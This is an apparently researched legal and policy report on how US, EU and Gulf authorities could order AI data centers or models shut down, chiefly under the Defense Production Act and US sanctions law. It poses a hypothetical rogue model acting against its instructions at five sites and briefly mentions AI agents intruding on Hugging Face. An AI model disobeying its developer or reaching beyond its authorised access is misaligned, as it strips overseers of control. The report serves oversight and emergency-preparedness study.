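# Emergency Legal Powers to Shut Down AI Data Centers in the United States, Europe and the Gulf

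## What must a shutdown order do, and what makes an emergency power fast or far-reaching?

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers and the electricity supply, cooling and network links they need. AI companies use data centers to train their most capable models and run them for customers. Some are now very large. In November 2026, one Texas campus held the equivalent of about a million Nvidia H100 chips (a common yardstick for AI computing) and had 824 megawatts of power for the computers alone, according to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a profile by the research group Epoch AI.

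An emergency power gives officials legal authority to act against a danger sooner than ordinary procedure allows. Governments have long had such powers over aircraft, chemical plants, bank accounts and electricity grids, but they have very few over AI. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments, from statutes to company policies, and found a binding requirement about stopping in only seven. No instrument in force covers the servers a system runs on, the chips inside them or the power supply.

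An urgent shutdown would therefore rely on laws written for other purposes. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, 2024) ranks the US candidates by likely usefulness. The most promising include the Defense Production Act, which lets the government steer industrial production; the export control rules; and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of many US sanctions. But the ranking covers oversight in general, and a power that works well for making a company report may work poorly for shutting down its machines.

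### Who controls what in a data center

Several companies own or run parts of the Abilene data center. *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* (Robb, 2025) reported that Lancium found the site and provides the power infrastructure, but has no further role. Crusoe constructed the buildings. According to the industry directory Baxtel, Crusoe leases them to Oracle, which runs the computing capacity for OpenAI. Oracle owns the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* describes a site powered partly by the grid and partly by gas burned on site. Cleanview, which tracks power projects, found an initial 360 megawatts of gas turbines in the permit documents. If the grid connection were cut, that capacity could power a little under half of the computers' present load.

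Other sites divide the roles differently. The data center operator runs the building and its machines. It may be the landowner or a separate firm the landowner hires, as Morgan Lewis' *Data Center Lease Considerations* explains. A cloud provider owns servers and sells the use of them over a network. A colocation tenant keeps its own servers in someone else's building. The developer trained the model and controls its weights, the numbers that make up the model. The electricity supplier may be a utility, a private generator or the site itself. Sometimes one company fills nearly all of these roles.

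The division matters most in colocation. Equinix's *Shared Responsibility Model*, which describes one large operator's own business, makes the customer responsible for most of the computing equipment and software. Colocation operators supply space and power and do not manage their customers' data, according to Uptime Institute's *Key players* (2025). Their European trade association, EUDCA, has argued that the separation is so strict that they cannot even report incidents inside clients' machines. Leases usually divide responsibility the same way. According to the law firm BCLP's *Structuring the next generation of data centre tenant agreements*, the landlord is responsible for the building and core infrastructure, and the tenant for its servers and the AI models on them.

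A colocation operator ordered to stop one model would therefore have no way to pick that model out. It could switch off the tenant's racks, but that would stop everything else running on them. Morgan Lewis' *Data Center Lease Considerations* (2025) notes that leases restrict access by landlords and their agents, so even entering the room may be a problem. Operators also owe their tenants growing sums, known as service credits, when they fail to meet promised service levels. A valid statutory order would normally excuse the breach, but an operator whose order is of doubtful validity has good reason to call its lawyers before shutting anything down.

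A cloud provider can probably find and close the account an order targets without shutting down the whole data center. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued that providers could enforce AI rules by restricting a customer's access to computing. Billing records and basic data on hardware use would probably let a provider tell a large training run from a model serving users, and measure how much computing each uses. But a provider can't see finer detail, such as what data a customer trains on, unless it can read the customer's code and data. It may therefore be unable to check for itself whether the government's complaint about a model is true.

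A developer may not control every copy of its model, even though it seems the natural recipient of a shutdown order because it knows the model and controls the weights. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers other companies' models through a service called Bedrock, and AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* states that those companies cannot enter the accounts in which Amazon runs their models. A developer that obeyed an order at once could shut down its own servers and still need Amazon to stop the copies on Bedrock.

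An AI agent is split further into a model, which only produces text or commands, and ordinary software, which carries out those commands by, for example, sending an email or placing an order. The two often run on different firms' servers. Perez identified six places to halt such a system: the model, its connections to outside tools, the server running the agent's software, the servers running the model, the chips, and the power supply. The software may still carry out commands it has already received after the model stops. Stopping only the software leaves the model available to everyone else who uses it, and someone can restart the software elsewhere. The developer, the deployer (the firm that puts the system to use) and the infrastructure operator can each stop only part of the system.

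The law follows these divisions only loosely. An order binds the persons it names, or the class of persons the statute allows it to cover. An order to the landowner does not oblige the tenant to act, and an order to the developer does not oblige the utility to open a breaker. Anyone outside the order can carry on as before, and a contract may require them to.

### Five kinds of order

The simplest kind of order requires someone to stop an activity. In March 2019, after two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration barred American operators from flying the Boeing 737 MAX and closed US airspace to it, without taking any aircraft from their owners. The equivalent for AI would be an order to stop running a named model. Such an order is quick to write, and it leaves the person who must obey it in control of the machines.

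Taking over a facility is a way to deal with an owner who refuses to shut it down. The state sends in its own people or appoints a manager to run the site or shut it down. Officials then need staff who understand the equipment, and the government usually has to pay for the property it takes.

A blocking order under sanctions law freezes a target's property and forbids dealings in it, so the target's banks, cloud provider and suppliers must stop serving it. The order does not directly shut down any machines, so its effect depends on how much the target relies on other companies. A developer that rents its computing could lose it within hours, but one that owns its servers and generates its own electricity might keep running for some time.

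The government can withdraw permission for an activity that requires a licence. For example, California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless taxi permits in October 2023 after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. US federal law requires no licence to run an AI model, so officials would have to rely on permits for related activities, such as exporting chips or operating generators.

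Finally, the government can cut off a data center's electricity, cooling, network connections or supply of new chips. Cutting off cooling is the least discussed of these options and may be the fastest, since servers fail within minutes without it, as the law firm Torys (2026) points out. But destroying the hardware is a drastic way to stop one program. A power cut can corrupt the logs that investigators would need afterwards, and it affects every tenant on the circuit. Backup power may also keep the data center running, as it did in two recent grid disconnections that Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) noted in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*.

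### How to read an emergency statute

Eight details determine what an official can do under an emergency law. Most of the examples below come from Perez's history of stopping powers, and few concern AI.

1. Trigger: the fact or finding that the statute requires. A Korean law on information technology allows agencies to demand an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body. Other statutes require proof that a company has broken a rule, which means an investigation first.
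2. Decision-maker. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant; the Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court. Under the Clean Air Act the environmental regulator may issue the order itself when a lawsuit is impracticable.
3. Addressee. Some laws bind only licence holders or the owners of certain equipment, and others almost anyone. If the statute does not cover the company with its hand on the switch, the rest of its terms hardly matter.
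4. Permitted content. The statute may allow a full stop, a partial one, or only a correction. When the US road safety regulator recalled some two million Teslas in 2023, the remedy was a software update, and every car stayed on the road.
5. Duration. Clean Air Act orders last up to sixty days. The 737 MAX order had no end date, and the regulator lifted it only in November 2020, twenty months later, once it had specified the repairs.
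6. Penalty. This may be a fine, loss of a licence, or punishment for contempt of court. A fine smaller than a day's revenue will not hurry a company that thinks the government is wrong.
7. Court review. What counts is whether a judge must approve the order beforehand, or can only undo it later, and whether it stays in force in the meantime. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a judge blocked a six-month ban on deepwater drilling because the government had treated every rig as equally dangerous. The government withdrew the ban and issued another to the same effect, and an appeals court held that the injunction had covered only the original.
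8. Territorial reach. Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order in 2017 that made Google remove search results worldwide. Two years later the EU's Court of Justice declined to require removal outside the Union in a different dispute with the same company.

### Speed and reach

Speed is the time from a government's decision to stop a system to a binding order on someone able to stop it. It usually depends on what triggers the power, who decides, and whether a court must approve the order first. Reach is the range of persons, activities and places an order can lawfully bind, and for how long. A power can be fast but limited in reach, or slow but far-reaching. China, Europe and the United States each grounded the 737 MAX within days of its second crash, on 11, 12 and 13 March 2019 respectively, but none of their regulators could ground it worldwide.

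Working out whom to serve with an order can add to the delay, because data center tenants often keep their identity private. In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets up a rating scheme under which data centers report on themselves and list their owner and operator separately. Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024) explains that the scheme also separates colocation from co-hosting, in which the operator provides shared computing as well as space. An official drafting an order would want to know which of the two a building is, because it indicates whether the operator controls the servers at all.

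Even a lawful order does not stop an activity by itself. The 737 MAX prohibition took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air fly on to their next planned landing. In a data center, somebody has to find the right servers, shut them down and check that the work has not moved elsewhere. Checking is the weak point. When the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum in 2021 to delete its face recognition models, it required the company's own sworn statement as proof. A halt can also happen without an order, as in July 2026, when the AI platform Hugging Face shut out an intrusion by OpenAI's agents. A halt does not recall messages already sent or reverse payments already made.

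### The test case

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses hypothetical scenarios, including loss of control over an AI system, to examine how well the US government could detect and respond to such threats. The test case uses the same method to compare different countries' legal powers on the same facts.

In this scenario, a US developer's model is acting against its instructions at five sites. US officials conclude that it must stop, but the developer disputes their finding and refuses. The officials want the model halted everywhere within 24 hours, and no other government is cooperating with them at the outset. The scenario generously assumes that they know where the sites are and that no copies run anywhere else. It leaves open whether the model has yet caused serious damage, because some legal triggers depend on that.

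| Site | Arrangement | Who could stop the model if the developer will not | Main practical difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | The developer leases computing from a US cloud provider | The cloud provider | The provider may want legal cover before it cuts off a large customer |
| Texas | The developer runs the campus and has its own gas generators | Nobody on the site; officials would have to enter or stop the gas | Losing the grid does not stop the generators |
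| Frankfurt | Colocation: the developer's servers, another company's building | The building's operator | The operator can cut power to the racks but cannot single out the model |
| London | Colocation, as in Frankfurt, but outside the EU | The building's operator | The same, and an order under EU law would not bind it |
| Abu Dhabi | A state-linked company operates the site, with US-made chips | The operator, or the government behind it | Washington has leverage over future chips more than over those already running |

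The 24 hours must cover both the order and the halt. If lawyers need 20 hours to produce a binding order, engineers have four hours left to carry out the halt. An order to the developer could in principle cover all five sites at once, but the developer's refusal makes that order unreliable. Officials therefore need someone else to act at each site, under four national legal systems.

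## Can the Defense Production Act be used to stop a data center?

The US Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to fill government orders before others and control how companies use scarce resources. Officials could probably use it to remove an AI model from rented computers in the United States. It would be harder to stop a company that owns its machines and refuses to obey, because the Act no longer lets the government take over property.

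### Is the Act still in force?

The Defense Production Act is in force on 5 December 2026, but its main powers have six days left. Congress must keep renewing them and is sometimes late. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two recent lapses, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. A spending law then revived the Act until 30 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). Its 2026 update records a further extension to 30 September 2026 in the annual defense bill.

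Another stopgap spending law set the present expiry date by replacing 30 September with 11 December (Congressional Record, 2026). It became law on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

On 3 December, Senate leaders were still negotiating a package that would combine a new stopgap funding measure with the defense bill, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). The White House has suggested funding the government through 31 March, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). The last three extensions of the Defense Production Act were clauses in bills of this kind, so its survival may well depend on this package.

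If the Act's main powers lapsed, officials could not issue new orders under them, and an existing shutdown order would be in doubt. A few provisions are permanent, including one that protects companies from lawsuits for obeying orders. A permanent clause of the Selective Service Act lets the president place compulsory orders for goods the armed forces need, but that would be little help in stopping a model.

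### What officials can order

Title I of the Act gives the president two powers. The priorities power lets him make a company accept a contract and perform it before its other work. The allocation power lets him distribute materials, services and facilities in whatever way he considers necessary to promote the national defense. Bullock notes that a 2012 executive order delegated both powers to six agencies. The Commerce Department is responsible for whatever the other five do not cover, which should include servers and computing services. Its authority does not extend to energy. A September 2026 order lets the Interior and Energy departments each use certain energy powers independently, according to *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026).

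Under the Commerce Department's rules (15 CFR part 700), a contract that uses the priorities power is rated either DO or DX. DX orders take priority over DO orders, and both take priority over unrated work. A company must generally accept a rated order for something it normally supplies, and it cannot charge more than it would for a comparable unrated order. It may refuse if the buyer will not meet its usual terms of sale or if the order is for something it does not supply. If it cannot deliver by the required date, it must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet.

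The time a company has to answer depends on the kind of order:

| Kind of rated order | Time to accept or reject |
|---|---|
| DO | 15 working days |
| DX | 10 working days |
| Emergency order to prepare for an imminent hazard | As the order specifies, but at least 12 hours |
| Emergency order in response to a hazard that has occurred | As the order specifies, but at least 6 hours |

Only the emergency deadlines would fit within the test case's 24 hours. Even then, the company could spend six or 12 hours deciding whether it had to accept the order before its engineers did anything. Officials could use the six-hour deadline only if the model had already caused some kind of emergency.

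Allocation orders come in three forms. A set-aside requires a company to reserve capacity for rated orders that officials expect to place later. An allotment caps how much of a resource anyone may devote to a particular use. A directive requires a company to take or refrain from certain actions. Under the rules, for example, a directive can stop production of an item or prohibit the use of selected services or facilities, both of which bear directly on a shutdown.

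An allocation order does not need a judge's prior approval, but it must give start and end dates. The company that receives it has no waiting period to accept or reject it. If the company cannot comply fully, it must tell Commerce immediately and do as much as it can. It may ask for a hardship exception but must obey the order in the meantime.

Under the same rules, Commerce may use allocations only when priority orders have failed to meet the government's needs or threaten severe and prolonged disruption to the economy. It must also spread the burden fairly, without making any company give up a disproportionate share of the civilian market. These conditions suit a shortage of a material such as steel better than an emergency caused by one company's AI model.

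### What counts as national defense

Both powers depend on a finding that the order will promote the "national defense", which the Act defines to include much more than military work. It also covers energy production, homeland security, space, emergency preparedness, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. Emergency preparedness covers natural disasters as well as accidents and disasters that people cause. Bullock reports that the federal committee coordinating use of the Act mentions terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters in its guidance.

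A model attacking a power grid or a hospital network would easily fit this definition, but the case would be weaker if the model had disobeyed its developer and harmed nobody. Officials would then have to argue that they were preparing for an imminent hazard, which the developer in the test case disputes.

Section 101(b) adds a limit for civilian markets. Before controlling the general distribution of a material, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without dislocating the civilian market so badly as to cause appreciable hardship. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition for any use of Title I, but the statute requires them only for controlling general distribution "in the marketplace".

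This difference could determine how quickly the government can issue an order. An order to remove one model from one provider's servers does not control the market for computing, so it probably does not need these findings. A nationwide rule about which AI companies may receive chips almost certainly does need them, and the 2012 executive order requires the president to approve them personally.

### Penalties and protection

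Under the Act, a person who willfully disobeys a Title I order faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, but the threat of prison may deter its executives. The government can also ask a federal court for an injunction, though getting one takes time. A company that defied the injunction could be fined far more than $10,000 for contempt.

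Title II of the original Act would have given officials a more direct remedy because it allowed the president to requisition property. Congress let it expire in 1953 along with three other titles, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The Selective Service Act still lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory military order, but the government must then run the plant to produce goods for the armed forces, so the law would be an odd basis for shutting down a data center.

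Section 707 of the Defense Production Act shields companies from damages and penalties for anything that results from complying with an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A cloud provider or colocation operator would therefore have little reason to worry about breaking its contract with the developer. Section 707 is permanent, but it covers only orders issued under the Act, so it might not help a company that obeyed an order issued while the Act's temporary provisions had lapsed. It also doesn't make the government pay the company's own losses. The Supreme Court settled this in 1996, in a case that makers of the herbicide Agent Orange brought after paying to settle veterans' claims.

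### Three ways to halt a model

The first method, and the most conventional use of the Act, is to fill the machines with government work. In the test case, the Defense Department could send the Virginia cloud provider a DX order for the computing capacity that the developer now rents. The provider sells computing to anyone, so it would have little ground to refuse, and section 707 would protect it from the developer's claims.

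But a priority order does not require anyone to stop the model. The provider has to displace other customers only as far as the government's work requires, and it could move the model to spare servers. To stop the model this way, officials would have to order all the capacity on which it might run, but the rules forbid them to order more than they need. They would also have to pay about $48 million a day for a campus with a million H100-equivalents, assuming a price of two dollars an hour for each.

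The method works even less well in Texas, where the developer runs its own campus. The developer may refuse an order for a service that it provides only to itself and has not sold in the past two years. It does sell access to its model, but an order for more access would keep the model running.

A second method would allocate the computing to someone else. Commerce could set an allotment of zero for the developer's model and reserve the freed servers for other users, such as the teams repairing the damage. It could do this without buying the capacity first, but it would have to show a real shortage and explain why one company should bear the whole burden. Its rules also call for a plan that includes a written determination, usually from the Defense Department or Homeland Security, that the program serves the national defense. Officials could write that determination in a day if they had a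 draft ready.

Bullock considers a more ambitious version, in which the government would allocate chips only to companies that met its licensing requirements, or order other companies to prioritize work other than dangerous models. He calls this more aggressive than any previous use of Title I and thinks it unlikely. It would also work too slowly for an emergency, because withholding new chips does not stop a model from running on chips already in use.

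The third method, a directive to stop running the model, is the fastest and the closest to what officials want. It can name the cloud provider as well as the developer, and it requires no purchase. Its weakness is its legal basis, because a regulation cannot give Commerce more power than the statute does, and the statute allows the president to "allocate" resources. It is hard to say what the government is allocating, or to whom, if it wants nobody to use the model.

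In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency set a precedent for using the allocation power to forbid something when it barred exports of certain masks and gloves without its approval. The rule took effect at once. Bullock overlooks it in writing that nobody had used the power since the Cold War. But the rule's purpose was to keep scarce supplies for Americans who needed them, which is a much more natural meaning of allocation than switching off a dangerous product.

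Officials could improve their chances by combining the methods in one order that requires the Virginia provider to stop running the model and to hold the same servers for emergency work. A court would ask whether the government really needed those servers. The order would look like an allocation if it did, but leaving the servers idle would suggest that the emergency work was a pretext for stopping the model.

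No version solves the problem in Texas. The developer would already be breaking the law by ignoring a directive, and officials would still have to go to court or find another way to stop the generators. The Act is even less useful against the Frankfurt, London and Abu Dhabi sites, because its regulations normally apply only to transactions in the United States and its territories.

### The information power

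Section 705 of the Act lets the government demand information from companies, inspect their premises and take sworn testimony. These powers could help officials find out who runs a data center and which models are on it, but officials can't use them to stop it.

In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden used section 705 of the Defense Production Act to direct the Commerce Department to collect information on AI. Companies developing the most powerful models had to report on their training, the security and ownership of the model weights, and the results of safety tests. Commerce said it had begun collecting the reports by 29 January 2024, as Bullock recounts. Earlier governments had mostly used section 705 for one-off surveys of particular industries, so a continuing duty to report was unusual, and Republican politicians and some industry groups questioned whether it was lawful.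 President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement but left section 705 unchanged.

### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to make it supply more of its technology rather than shut down. Anthropic was taking part in a $200 million military pilot program, according to Good Morning America's *Pentagon gives Anthropic ultimatum on AI technology* (2026). The company refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance within the United States or in weapons in which AI makes the final targeting decisions.

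On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and demanded that the company drop its restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had until 5:01 p.m. on Friday to comply. Pentagon officials warned that if it refused, they could cancel its contract, declare it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, according to the Associated Press.

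Reports differed on how the Pentagon would use the Act. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) described a threat to use the existing software without the company's agreement. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) described a threat to make Anthropic tailor its model to the military's needs. A demand for the existing software would have resembled an ordinary rated order, although Anthropic could have argued that its restrictions were part of its usual terms of sale. A tailored model would have been a product that the company did not supply, which is a recognized ground for refusing an order.

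Amodei rejected the demand on 26 February. In a statement that DW quoted, he wrote that, to the company's knowledge, the two exceptions had not held back the armed forces' use of its models. The government then used its position as a customer, not the Act, to punish Anthropic. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk, which also threatened its business with military contractors.

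Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco issued a preliminary injunction against both measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The judge delayed the injunction for a week to let the government appeal. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation that the Pentagon had made under a separate procurement law. Both were early rulings on temporary relief.

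The first ruling came 17 days after Anthropic sued. At that pace, a ruling would come too late to interrupt a 24-hour shutdown, although judges can issue a temporary restraining order much faster when a company shows that it can't wait. The Pentagon never carried out its threat to use Title I, so neither court had to decide how far that title applies to an AI model.

### Broad and narrow readings

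Lawyers who read the Act broadly start with its text. The allocation clause leaves the manner, conditions and extent of allocation to the president's judgment. Farber (2026) observes in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* that the Act seems to provide for fairly heavy-handed government control of the economy, as a wartime law might.

A wartime precedent gives some support to a broad reading of Title I. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered most American gold mines to close so that their workers and equipment could go to mines producing metals for the war. The wartime law on allocation used much the same language as Title I does now, except that it required the president to find a shortage first. The order can therefore be cited as evidence that closing a business has long been a way to allocate what it uses. The counterargument is that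 the government wanted the miners elsewhere, while the purpose of an AI shutdown is the closure itself.

Critics of the 2023 reporting order take the narrow view that the Act is about production, not restriction. Bullock finds that argument legally dubious. But Bullock is answering an objection to collecting information, which the Act expressly authorizes, and the same objection is stronger against an order to shut something down. Recent practice also supports the critics. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the government used its priorities power mainly to get more masks, ventilators and vaccine supplies. In October 2026, President Trump invoked the Act to increase oil production (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*).

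Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that presidents of both parties have stretched "national defense" until the Act became a general tool for intervening in the economy. This is mainly a policy objection. In court, a developer would more likely cite *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court held that agencies need clear permission from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political importance. It would also cite *Youngstown* (1952), which ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The *West Virginia* argument would be strong against a licensing system for the whole AI industry but weaker against a short-term order covering one model after an attack, which is probably the most a careful government would try.

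Congress may soon narrow Title I. A House committee voted 41–0 in April 2026 for the DPA Modernization Act, which would extend the law to September 2031. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would limit the president's use of the priorities power to a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. It had no Senate counterpart by mid-August. If the bill passed, it would do little to slow a shutdown, because a president can declare a national emergency by signing a declaration.

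## Can US sanctions powers freeze a data center?

Most US sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which Congress passed in 1977. During a national emergency, it lets the president freeze property and forbid business dealings without asking a judge first. A president could use it to cut a foreign AI company off from American computers within hours. It would be much harder to use against an American company running its model in the United States, because the Act covers foreign threats and property in which foreigners have an interest.

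### What the president must find

The U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* chapter sets three conditions:

1. The president must declare a national emergency, which takes only a signature.
2. The emergency must concern an unusual and extraordinary threat to US national security, foreign policy or the economy, and the threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad.
3. The order must concern property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest", and it must bind a person or property under US jurisdiction.

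Once these conditions are met, the president may prohibit the use of the property as well as its sale or transfer. The president must consult Congress before acting where possible and report to it immediately afterward, but neither requirement has to delay an order.

A new threat requires a new emergency declaration, though officials may find that an existing one fits. Bullock describes a 2015 emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which the Biden administration relied on to propose that cloud providers verify their foreign customers. A model attacking American networks from servers overseas might fall under it. But in June 2025 President Trump limited sanctions under the 2015 order to foreign persons, so he would have to amend the order before using it against a US developer.

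### From signature to freeze

The president usually signs an executive order describing who may face sanctions, and the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control then adds names to its list. Both steps can happen on one day, as on 15 April 2021, when President Biden signed an order on Russia and the Treasury listed six Russian technology companies. A listing takes effect at once, normally without warning, because a target that knew it was coming could move its money.

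A listing acts as a blocking order. The company still owns its property, but Americans may not pay it, take its money or supply it with anything, including electricity and gas, unless the Treasury grants a licence. In a shutdown, officials would want to issue a licence immediately so engineers could power the machines down safely and preserve the logs.

The Act also lets the president block property during an investigation, a power Congress added in October 2001. That power would help the government in the test case, where the developer disputes its finding.

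Penalties are much heavier than under the Defense Production Act. A person who willfully breaks an order faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The civil fine is $250,000, which the Treasury adjusts for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Twice the value of a large cloud contract could be billions of dollars. Companies that comply in good faith are safe from lawsuits, so the Virginia cloud provider would have the legal protection it wants.

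Freezing property does not make the government its owner. The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* section lets the president confiscate property only when the United States is in armed hostilities or foreigners have attacked it, and only from foreigners involved in the hostilities or attack. President Bush used this power in March 2003 to take frozen Iraqi government funds. This power would not let officials take the campus in Texas.

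### Can the Act reach an American company?

American ownership does not fully protect assets from a freeze. In December 2001 the Treasury froze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity, while it investigated suspected links to terrorism. A federal appeals court in Chicago refused to lift the freeze. The court reasoned that foreigners had an interest in the charity's money because it was held for the benefit of people abroad, even though an American corporation had legal title.

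Other judges have been stricter about procedure. In 2011 the federal appeals court for the western states held that the Treasury needed a warrant to freeze the assets of an Oregon charity. Courts often excuse the lack of a warrant in an emergency, but a developer would certainly challenge a freeze imposed without one.

Unlike these charities, an AI developer holds its computers for its own business, so officials would have to look for a foreign interest elsewhere.

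Foreign shareholders are the most obvious foreign link to many AI companies. The Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX, for example, has invested in OpenAI. But a shareholder owns part of a company, not its servers. If any foreign stake were enough to bring a company under the Act, it would cover almost every listed company in America. In practice, the Treasury treats a company as frozen when sanctioned persons together own at least half of it. Below that level, it generally freezes only their shares.

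Foreign customers' contracts with the developer are a form of property. Bullock suggests the government could require US developers to pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad. An order ending foreign subscriptions would have a fairly clear basis in the Act, subject to its exemption for information, but the model would keep running for American customers.

The legal case for a freeze is strongest when the building is foreign-owned. Japan's NTT, for instance, runs data centers in northern Virginia. Such a building is plainly property in which a foreign national has an interest, and the Act lets the president prohibit its use. The same argument works for chips leased from a foreign company or pledged to a foreign bank as security for a loan.

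But the Act also forbids using its powers for any purpose except dealing with the declared foreign threat. An innocent Japanese landlord would have no connection with that threat. The developer could argue that officials were using the landlord's nationality as a pretext, much as it could argue against a Defense Production Act order for idle servers.

The threat must also be substantially foreign. Three of the five sites in the test case are abroad, so the president could reasonably make that finding if the copies there were attacking American systems. Courts seldom question such findings. But a foreign threat would not create a foreign interest in the machines in Virginia or Texas. Unless a foreign landlord, lender or chip owner had an interest in one of those sites, an order against the site would rest on the developer's foreign shareholders or customers and would probably fail in court.

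But until a court intervened, a full freeze would require the gas supplier in Texas to stop deliveries, and the generators would eventually run out of fuel even if the developer ignored the order.

### Foreign developers and operators

The Virginia case would be much simpler if a foreign developer were renting the servers. The developer's contract, account and data would be property in which a foreign national had an interest. The Treasury could put the developer on its sanctions list, and the cloud provider would have to cut it off the same day.

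The Commerce Department has used the Act successfully against foreign software. On 20 June 2024 it announced a ban on Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus programs. It allowed new sales until 20 July and software updates until 29 September so that customers had time to switch to other products. Kaspersky closed its American business.

In Abu Dhabi the operator is foreign, so the Treasury could list it too. American banks and suppliers would then have to stop dealing with it, but the chips already in the building would keep running until the operator or its government switched them off. Listing a company tied to a friendly government would also be a serious diplomatic step, and Washington would probably gain more by only threatening to do it.

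The Act is even weaker in Frankfurt and London. A US order could forbid the developer from using its racks there, but the developer is already refusing to cooperate, and the companies that run the buildings are outside ordinary US jurisdiction. Foreign subsidiaries of American companies raise further problems, partly because European law can forbid compliance with some US sanctions.

A November 2024 ruling casts some doubt on whether software counts as property. A federal appeals court in New Orleans held that the Treasury could not sanction the self-executing code behind Tornado Cash, a service that obscures cryptocurrency payments, because nobody could own or control that code. The ruling should not help an AI developer that controls the model on its own servers. It might matter more if copies of the model had spread to places where nobody controlled them.

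### The exemption for information

The Act does not let the president regulate the import or export of information, "directly or indirectly". Congress added this exemption in 1988, after officials seized magazines and books from embargoed countries, and widened it in 1994 to cover newer media. A separate exemption protects personal communications that transfer nothing of value.

In 2020 the government tried to use the Act to shut down two Chinese-owned apps, TikTok and WeChat. President Trump signed both orders on 6 August, and Commerce listed the banned transactions on 18 September. The lists barred app stores from carrying the apps. They also barred companies from providing internet hosting that kept the apps working, which is close to telling data centers to stop running a program. Judges blocked every ban before it took effect:

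| Ban | Due to take effect | First injunction | Days after Commerce listed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeChat | 20 September | 19 September | 1 |
| TikTok in app stores | 27 September | 27 September | 9 |
| TikTok hosting and network services | 12 November | 30 October | 42 |

WeChat's users, rather than its owner, brought the first case on 21 August. In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held hearings on three successive days, then blocked the ban on free speech grounds. Many Chinese speakers in the United States had no practical substitute for the app. The judge found little evidence that a complete ban would address the government's security concerns, and pointed to narrower measures such as keeping WeChat off government devices.

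TikTok and its owner, ByteDance, sued on 18 September 2020 and asked for an injunction five days later. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020) on 27 September, hours before the app-store ban was due to begin. The government argued that the ban covered only dealings between businesses and left users alone. The judge answered that the ban's purpose was to reduce TikTok's American users to zero, so it at least indirectly regulated the films, photographs and news they exchanged with people abroad.

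On 26 September, a judge in Pennsylvania refused a group of TikTok creators a temporary restraining order, partly because they had not shown that the later bans would do them irreparable harm, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *TikTok Creators Win Injunction Halting Trump Administration TikTok Ban* (2021). On 30 October the same judge blocked all the TikTok bans, including the one on hosting. The Washington court followed on 7 December, also finding that Commerce had probably broken administrative law by failing to consider alternatives, according to the law firm Wiley's *Another Court Loss for President's TikTok Ban, Questions Loom About the Future*.

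These cases were exceptions. Courts have usually been highly deferential to presidents who use the Act, according to Mayer Brown's *US Commerce Department Identifies Prohibited Transactions with WeChat But Implementation Delayed* (2020). The government had also given its opponents time to sue. The WeChat order delayed the ban by 45 days, even though it included a finding that advance notice would make the order ineffective. If a freeze took effect when signed, the model could be off before anyone got to court, although a judge might order it restored within days.

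An AI model that sends text and images to users abroad closely resembles TikTok for this purpose. The developer's foreign customers may supply the foreign interest the Act requires, but the exemption may protect what those customers receive.

The government can reply that, under Treasury rules, the exemption covers only material that already exists when the transaction takes place, and a chatbot writes its answers on request. A federal appeals court accepted that rule in 2011, in the case of an engineer who had supplied chemical-industry software to Iranian companies. But the court was partly deferring to the Treasury, and in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies in that way. The government can also argue that model weights sent abroad don't count as information, which Bullock notes is unclear.

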